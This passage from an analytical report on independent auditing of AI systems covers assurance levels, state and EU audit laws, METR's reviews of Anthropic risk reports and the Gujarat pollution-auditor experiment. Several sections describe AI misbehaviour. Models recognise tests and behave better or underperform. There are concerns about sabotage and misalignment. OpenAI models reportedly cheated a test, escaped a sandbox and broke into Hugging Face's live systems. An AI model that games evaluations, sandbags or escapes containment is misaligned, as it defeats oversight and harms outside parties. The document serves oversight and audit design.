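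Their doubts were mostly about fitting the method to real projects. The data scientist thought the definitions of designers and deployers could be too broad for some organisations. The director pointed out that the work does not divide neatly into steps, because development teams often return to earlier stages, and that the matrix will need updating as good practice changes. Kim and colleagues conclude that reviewers must adapt the questions to each project and need training to do so. Adapting the questions would have helped the end-user of the housing tool, but it also makes results harder to compare, and allowing comparison is one of the main reasons for having a standard method.

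The people interviewed also worried about time and money. They suggested concentrating on high-risk systems, asking people fewer questions about stages they know little about, and perhaps replacing some interviews with emails. The first two suggestions would save effort with little harm to the review. Emails are riskier, because staff can agree on their answers beforehand and the reviewer loses the chance to follow up an unexpected remark.

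### The case for an early review

Kim and colleagues argue that a review is probably most valuable when a project is still a proposal. A reviewer who had spoken to the intended users of the document-tagging tool might have saved the firm the cost of building it. An early review also comes when people remember the decisions better and fewer staff have left.

The argument is reasonable, but it rests largely on hindsight about one failed project. Leaders who wanted to be seen using AI might have ignored an unfavourable review or never commissioned one. An early review also has less to examine, because only nine of the 41 rows concern the proposal stage and a reviewer cannot test safeguards that nobody has built. An organisation with money for only one review would have to choose between checking whether a project is worth starting and checking whether the finished system works. Skipping the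 later review would be hard to justify for a tool that affects access to housing.

### How much the trials prove

In the trials, two researchers used the interviews in very different organisations and learned about real problems. Kim and colleagues treat this as early evidence that the method is effective. They have tested it more than most tools for responsible AI are tested. In earlier research they cite, about two-thirds of such tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

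However, the researchers did not compare their method with any other. An experienced auditor who asked staff what had gone wrong might have heard the same complaints. Kim and colleagues accept that one-off expert reviews may find similar problems, but say a standard method makes expectations consistent and results comparable. Two reviews without published ratings cannot demonstrate either advantage. It is also not known how many problems the reviewers missed. Because they had designed the method themselves, they may have found it easier to use than an outside firm would.

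The published matrix of criteria may be the study's most useful product for now, because anyone can read and challenge it. PwC (2025) listed subjects such as bias, data and monitoring when it announced its own AI assurance service in June 2025, but did not explain in the announcement what a system must achieve to get a good result. Brown wants the field to develop criteria for how AI systems behave instead of reinventing accountants' rules on independence and reporting. The Carnegie Mellon matrix only partly meets this need, because it gives detailed criteria for a team's work but lets the team set its own targets for accuracy and fairness.

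The researchers also did not follow up to see whether either organisation fixed the problems or whether fixing them reduced harm. They say a proper test would be a randomised study over several years. Some organisations would use the method and act on its recommendations, while others would use a different method or carry on as before. For housing tools, such a study could compare how often each agency wrongly passed over people who qualified for help.

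## Outside audits of the companies building the most capable models

The Carnegie Mellon researchers collected no data, models or documents from the two systems they reviewed. Outsiders have the same difficulty getting information from the companies that build "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The risks are greater with these models because many other products run on them and the most capable could help criminals carry out cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with deep access to confidential information examine the companies themselves.

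### Why published information is not enough

Frontier developers publish a good deal about their models, but outsiders cannot safely rely on it. Developers have to keep some details secret because those details would help people get around the safeguards. They seldom publish the exact conditions of a test or disclose whether anyone softened or left out a bad result. They are also under commercial pressure to release the models they are judging. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside testing by government institutes in the UK and the US has already found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed.

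The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

The scope is this broad because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead people about the company. A developer might have a well-guarded public chatbot while its own staff use a stronger version with wider permissions. Engineers might relax a filter soon after an audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm when other software links many of its actions together. Or the company might protect its public service well but store the trained model carelessly, so that a thief could run a copy without filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen.

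An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation but gives little evidence about any one of its models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine both the organisation and its models.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much an auditor could have found out, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

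| Level | Duration | Access | Deception the auditor could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off; a few internal documents | None that is deliberate, because the auditor largely takes the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Closer access to the main systems; sample logs, decision records and interviews across the company | Selective reporting of test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
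| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Even small hidden training runs, unless the method of evasion is completely new |

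At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That statement could be true even if the company had not disclosed a stronger model. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model under audit is the one customers use.

From AAL-3 upwards, the auditor tries to account for the company's computing power. If the company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and its records cover 85, the auditor would have to find out whether the other 15 are due to idle time, poor record-keeping or an undisclosed model. AAL-4 is meant for situations as serious as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

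Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they call both dates uncertain. They very roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, so cost alone is a weak reason for a large developer to refuse an AAL-2 audit.

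The word "audit" may be too strong for work at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level. The researchers acknowledge that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. A reader told only that a company "passed an independent audit" should ask which assurance level the audit met.

### How developers describe outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members build frontier models. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outside assessors to confirm the company's own work, challenge it with different methods, or supply skills and staff the company lacks.

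An assessor can check the company's work by re-running its tests, reviewing their design, or tracing the argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. These methods catch different faults. Re-running a cybersecurity test might reveal a scoring error, while reviewing its design might show that it measures skill at puzzles rather than the ability to attack a real network.

An assessor who challenges the company's work chooses the methods and may, for example, try to get past the filters as a criminal would. This can reveal dangers the company never thought to test for.

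The third use, supplying extra skills and staff, is valuable but is not independent assurance as accountants or ISO/IEC use the term. A biologist who designs a test under the developer's direction is helping with the developer's internal assessment. If the developer then announces that "outside experts" took part, readers could easily mistake the biologist's work for an independent check.

The Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues also differ on who controls the assessment. In the Forum's account, developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most useful, and the assessments complement internal work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and widen the scope when they find something worrying. The Forum's approach suits a company that wants to improve its tests, but it is less reassuring to an outsider who suspects that the company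 chose what to show.

### European duties

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must evaluate them and reduce the risks. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that sets out how to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined that month, but following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act.

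Signatories to the code commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model, in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the signatory has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluations and request access to models. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The 36-person team is the unit that evaluates models. The Act also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for this work, so outside reviewers could work for the regulator as well as for developers.

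### American laws and proposals

No US federal law yet requires outside audits of frontier developers, but several states and members of Congress have taken up the idea. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | Role of outside reviewers | Status |
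|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but need no audit | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of compliance | Signed in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Criteria for verification organisations and a register of auditors | Signed in September 2026; register due by January 2029 |
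| Great American AI Act (federal) | Audits twice a year by licensed verification organisations | Draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Introduced in July 2026; had not reached the House floor by 17 September |

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 use nearly the same definitions (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million. A "catastrophic" risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. This definition excludes a hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of applicants,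 even if a large developer built the underlying model.

#### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require these audits. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier AI safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but can require the auditor to read it on site without taking notes.

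The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material departures and assesses internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they operate as intended. That would be progress, but the developer still writes the safety framework and defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so an auditor could find that a company fully followed a weak framework. The same problem arises under ISO/IEC 42001 when a company sets its own objectives.

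The penalties are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's 3% rule, a developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

#### California and Congress

From 2029, California's two newest AI auditing laws will allow only registered auditors to carry out certain audits of compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

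The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would have the director of CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, license the verification organisations (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* adds that the draft would shield these organisations from liability. That might attract more firms to the work, but it would also weaken one reason to do it carefully.

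The FRONTIER Act takes up part of that draft as a separate bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

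The proposals also differ on what should happen after a bad result. Fathom, which campaigns for such audits, compares three proposals in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The Great American AI Act would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter one, while OpenAI's would give the government little more than an advisory role. An audit that isn't backed by such powers can still embarrass a company, but only if the public learns the result.

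### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. One section covered AI that speeds up AI research, which could improve models faster than people can develop safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that section and published its conclusions in November in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

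#### What METR saw

Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other confidential data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site, METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The review took roughly half a year of one person's work and covered a single kind of risk.

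The work comes close to AAL-2 in duration and access. It did not cover the whole company, so it provides little evidence of, for example, how well Anthropic protects its models from theft.

#### What METR disputed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

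The public and private versions of the report also gave different impressions. The commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording is literally true of 1.97, but a reader would probably imagine a lower number, and only someone who had seen the private version could have pointed this out.

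#### What nobody outside could check

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that, on Anthropic's index of test scores, the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Even with deep access, METR could not settle the matter, because much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations.

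The public cannot weigh most of that evidence because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so readers know that important evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it means.

An October review of another part of the same report had the reverse problem. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger that AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic redacted nothing, although it had the right to veto the whole review. However, the three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence but could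 not independently check the evidence.

METR tried a similar approach with more companies in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR says it had more access to confidential information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind.

### Models that recognise a test

However much access an auditor has, a test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in it as it does elsewhere. Models can increasingly detect when they are being evaluated, which is called evaluation awareness. Test scenarios are often tidier than real life, and a model may have seen similar ones in training. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, or perform worse if the test measures dangerous skills.

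The sampling formula from the hiring case gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate of dangerous behaviour if a model does nothing dangerous in 300 independent tests. But if the model recognised 270 of those tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. The auditor would not know which 30 those were.

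METR raised the issue earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to PulseAugur's automated news summary, *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but was concerned that evaluation awareness might weaken the tests of the model's behaviour.

Auditors can make their tests more realistic, for instance by imitating ordinary customers' requests. They can also read the model's written reasoning or study its internal workings for signs that it has detected the test, but this requires more access than the ability to send it questions. Monitoring real use avoids the problem, but by then the model can already do harm. None of these methods is reliable enough alone, so an auditor who reports good behaviour should also report how often the model appeared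 to recognise the test.

### Tests that reach real systems

Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. According to Stan, the models were trying to cheat on the test when they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

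The developer ran this test itself, but outside auditors face the same danger. They often need to study a model with its safeguards switched off to see what could happen if the safeguards failed, and switching them off makes an accident more serious.

Before such a test, the auditor and the developer should confirm that the test network is isolated, rather than rely on a diagram or on instructions to the model. Someone with the authority and the means to stop the test should watch it as it runs. The contract should settle who warns an outside company if something goes wrong and who pays for the damage.

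A test environment that resembles the real internet is harder for a model to recognise as a test, but connecting it to the real internet puts people outside the test at risk. A convincing imitation of the internet avoids both problems but is expensive to build.

### Secrecy, scarce auditors and missing standards

Developers object that deep access could expose trade secrets or help attackers. Other industries limit such risks with confidentiality agreements, on-site reading rooms and small teams whose members take no part in commercial decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. Software can also let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but when they wrote, it had been tried only on small systems not in commercial use.

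Critics of the developers worry, conversely, that confidentiality will hide bad results. A reviewer can reduce this risk by assessing the redactions. For the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) had the unredacted text and considered whether each redaction was justified, fairly balanced against the public interest, and material. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Illinois law, by contrast, requires developers to send the state only a redacted copy.

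The shortage of auditors is harder to answer. Latham & Watkins warn that traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Joint teams are the obvious short-term remedy. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. The think tank interface wants EU institutions and governments to help create more assessors through grants and competitions. But if every large developer needs an annual audit before enough competent teams exist, many audits will be superficial.

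The lack of agreed standards is a problem even for good auditors. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that people disagree about the main risks, and that it is very difficult to build tests that measure what they are supposed to. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

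Audits should not wait for finished standards, because auditors can already check specific claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it described and released the model it tested. METR did not need an international standard to compare "not yet 2" with 1.97. An overall verdict that a company is safe does require agreed criteria, because without them two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

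## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

METR could examine Anthropic's confidential data only because Anthropic agreed. The hiring vendor would likewise choose and pay its own certification body. A company that does this can switch reviewers if it dislikes the findings, and reviewers know this. The best experiment on how much this arrangement distorts reviews concerns factory pollution.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

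*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting kinds of plant have needed a yearly audit by outside specialists since 1996. The plants in the study hired and paid their own auditors, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured the pollution in smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

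The rules for auditors were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its right to audit. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

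The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
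| Repeat measurements | Auditors expected none | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

Each plant had a 20% chance of a repeat measurement. If the colleges picked plants independently, an auditor who invented readings at ten plants would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of a repeat visit to at least one of them.

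### False reports and their effect on pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, whose auditors did not expect the check. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did.

The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. If the plants had deliberately aimed just below the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

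Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to make a false report of this kind. Some false reporting continued, since they still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because the fifteen firms that worked under both systems in the second year reported more violations at plants they were assigned to than at plants that hired them.

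About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

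Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly above. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. New York's bias audits have no pass mark, so making auditors there more honest might change the published ratios without changing the software.

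### Which change made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They had good reasons to combine them. Plants that could still choose would look for a lenient auditor even if a central pool paid the fee, and without repeat measurements, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings as before.

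There is slightly more evidence about the reward for accuracy, because it began a year later. When it started, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to other plants. This suggests that the reward helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, and something else could have changed at the same time. A government or company that copied only the cheapest part of the package should not expect an 80% fall in false reports.

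The researchers estimate that the whole package cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures are far from definitive, and that results might weaken over time if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Repeating the measurements on an AI system

The colleges could return to the same chimney, typically ten days later, and use the same technology as the auditor. Some evidence about AI is just as easy to recheck. For example, a second reviewer could recalculate the hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.80 from the same logs.

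A check on new data is much weaker. If the second reviewer used the next quarter's applicants, and there were a similar number of them, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere between about 0.56 and 1.14, so the reviewer would notice only a grossly false result.

Many harms from AI are even harder for a second reviewer to measure again. Nobody knows how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a catastrophe that has never happened has no observed rate. The vendor may also have replaced the model before the second reviewer arrives.

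Paying reviewers for accuracy is risky where the answer depends on judgement, as with many scores in the Carnegie Mellon matrix. Two honest reviewers might disagree, and a reviewer whose fee depended on agreement would have a reason to guess what the other would write. The second reviewer can still repeat a procedure, for instance by planting new wrong rejections, or check whether the first reviewer's records support the conclusion.

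### What AI reviewers report

There is no comparable experiment on AI reviewers, but some reviewers have described their market in interviews. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people, including auditors, model evaluators, trainers and members of standards bodies, between November 2024 and February 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology published the study. Several interviewees had a commercial interest in the subject, including the heads of the auditing firms BABL AI and Eticas.

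The study contains little direct evidence of client pressure. The researchers warn that professional norms may "erode under market pressures to deliver quickly or satisfy client demands", but they quote no reviewer who had softened a finding. The absence of such a quote is weak evidence that softening does not happen, since few reviewers would admit to it and the interviews were about how to build a profession. The study also reports little about access to clients' systems, although access was a common complaint when Groves and other colleagues interviewed New York's bias auditors.

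The researchers cite evidence that the supply of outside AI reviews exceeds demand. Reviewers who are short of work can't easily risk upsetting a client.

Interviewees said much more about missing standards. They agreed that no set of standards for AI is generally accepted, and many found the existing ones too vague. One auditor complained that a company could meet some requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 with either hardly any effort or an enormous amount. Vague criteria make client pressure more dangerous, because a reviewer can give the client the benefit of every doubt without writing anything false. Several interviewees thought that clear standards would help reviewers show their independence. But many of them also thought that their own organisation should write the standards or certify the professionals, which creates another conflict of interest.

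The study's glossary defines "third-party" more strictly than ISO/IEC's vocabulary does. It applies the term only to reviewers who have no contract with the organisation under review, which would make most ISO/IEC 42001 audits "second-party".

Groves and colleagues make seven recommendations:

- define which skills every reviewer needs and which belong to particular fields
- certify professionals in separate specialisms
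- include AI assurance in national training programmes
- write specialised standards as well as general ones
- encourage assurance among organisations that use AI, as well as those that build it
- show clients how assurance serves both their business and public accountability
- develop strong professional norms and an ethical culture

These would probably make reviewers more competent, but none of them changes who chooses or pays the reviewer. The advice to appeal to clients' business priorities could even increase the pressure on reviewers, because a reviewer who has promised a client easier sales has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. The researchers accept that an ethical culture needs formal accountability to support it. One interviewee wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027. That would bring reviewers more work, but Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and the plants still bought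 false reports.

### The accusations against Delve

Another company can also come between the client and the auditor, an issue raised by the dispute over the US start-up Delve. Delve sells software that automates compliance work, mainly for security and privacy requirements. In 2026 an anonymous former client accused it of generating fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for dubious foreign firms, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that the accuser alleged identical audit reports and invented evidence of safeguards. The original post, DeepDelver's *Delve*, also alleges that the company hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures that nobody had put in place.

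Delve's founders deny the allegations. They called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. The company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. According to a timeline from Infinity Compliance, Delve also said it had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer. One founder apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and promised customers a new network of auditors and free repeat audits.

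The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and Inc. names three customers that said they were moving to rivals. Neither step proves fraud, and both press reports present the claims as allegations.

Whether or not the accusations are true, the promise of a new auditor network suggests that Delve influenced which auditors its customers used. A company that sells preparation software and also introduces the auditor has a reason to favour auditors who approve its customers quickly. A bank that receives a supplier's compliance report should therefore ask who introduced the auditor and who paid them.

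### Remedies compared

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on consulting for the same client | Reviewers do not judge their own advice or fear losing a consulting contract | They still depend on the client for the review fee |
| Rotation | No reviewer grows too close to a client over many years | The client chooses the next reviewer |
| Assignment by a third party | The client cannot shop for a lenient reviewer | The assigned reviewer may still do poor work |
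| Repeat checks | False reports are more likely to come to light | They work only for things that somebody can measure again |
| Reviewer liability | A negligent report can cost the reviewer money | Injured people must discover the fault and prove their loss |

Banning reviewers from consulting is the easiest remedy to adopt, and certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 already face such a ban. But the company under review can still hire a different reviewer the next year, even if the current one does no consulting.

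Gujarat's three-year rotation limit did not prevent false reports. In the United States, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of company auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which reformed company auditing, did not include it. Rotation also loses what a reviewer has learned about a complicated client, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better for such clients. Developers of frontier AI have so few qualified auditors to choose from that they might soon return to the first one.

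Having a third party assign reviewers is the most direct way to stop clients from choosing their own, but it requires a pool of interchangeable reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A regulator would struggle to find 42 that could test a frontier model, though it might find enough to recalculate impact ratios. Without any new law, several employers that use the same hiring tool could choose a reviewer together and split the fee. The vendor would still have to grant access, but it could not dismiss the reviewer for reporting a poor result.

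A cheaper reform is to change when the client pays. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment in advance, so that an agency kept its fee even if the client disliked the rating. Any contract for an AI review could include the same term. The client could then no longer withhold the fee over a review it disliked, but the reviewer would still have a reason to please the client in the hope of repeat business.

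The Gujarat experiment did not test liability. For AI, liability would work best where a customer had relied on a report and could show a financial loss. It would work less well for a rejected job applicant, who would usually not know that a review had taken place. Liability could also make reviewers word their conclusions so narrowly that nobody could use them, and small firms might be unable to afford the insurance.

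For AI, the strongest combination is probably to have an outside party assign the reviewer and to recheck whatever can be measured again. Of these remedies, only those two were part of the package that worked in Gujarat.

### The comparison with financial audit

One objection is that companies have long paid their own financial auditors, and investors still rely on the audits. In the United States, the PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Investors can sue, and a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, rather than the managers whose figures are being audited. A large audit firm that helps one client cheat also risks its reputation with all its other clients. On this view, AI reviewers need supervision, and who pays them matters much less.

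The Gujarat results partly support the objection. Auditors there could in theory lose their certification, but hardly anyone checked their readings, so repeat measurements may account for much of the improvement. Duflo and colleagues also mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in the ordinary market.

But finance also provides evidence that it matters who pays. The researchers cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. Those companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. Rating a company's debt is different from auditing its accounts, but the conflict of interest is similar. The researchers add that, in recent American experience, a few large firms with reputations to protect did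 not keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

Many AI reviewers are paid by their clients, but no equivalent of the PCAOB supervises them. Accreditation bodies examine those that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but a firm can sell technical tests or bias audits without anyone inspecting its work, and the proposed overseer for auditors of frontier companies does not exist. The success of financial audit is a good argument for creating such supervision, but it gives little reason to trust client-paid AI reviews without it.

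## What a board should decide before commissioning a review

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her too and stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed that the taxi drove on after stopping.

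### The two Cruise reviews

Cruise and two GM companies jointly hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise (2024) later filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates driverless taxis.

| | Quinn Emanuel | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What Cruise told regulators, other officials and the press | Why the taxi hit the woman and then moved again |
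| Evidence | Over 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current or former staff and contractors | Sensor data, video, maintenance records, an inspection of the taxi and talks with Cruise's engineers |
| Left out | The safety of the taxis and Cruise's safety processes | Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology |
| Publication | In full | With many redactions |

Exponent found that the taxi's software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its digital map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman as well, though an attentive one would not have driven on without checking.

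Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. In the briefings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the crash and waited for questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, were mainly a paralegal's responsibility and also omitted the dragging.

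Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two conclusions do not directly contradict each other, because the charge concerned a written report and Quinn Emanuel's reasoning about intent mostly concerned the briefings. But a director who had taken Quinn Emanuel's finding as proof that nobody meant to mislead regulators would have been surprised by the admission.

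The exclusions matter just as much. The lawyers left safety to Exponent, whose engineers studied only one crash. Each limit was sensible on its own, but neither firm examined whether Cruise's safety processes should have caught the software fault before the taxi carried passengers. The boards would have needed a third review or a wider brief for Exponent to find out.

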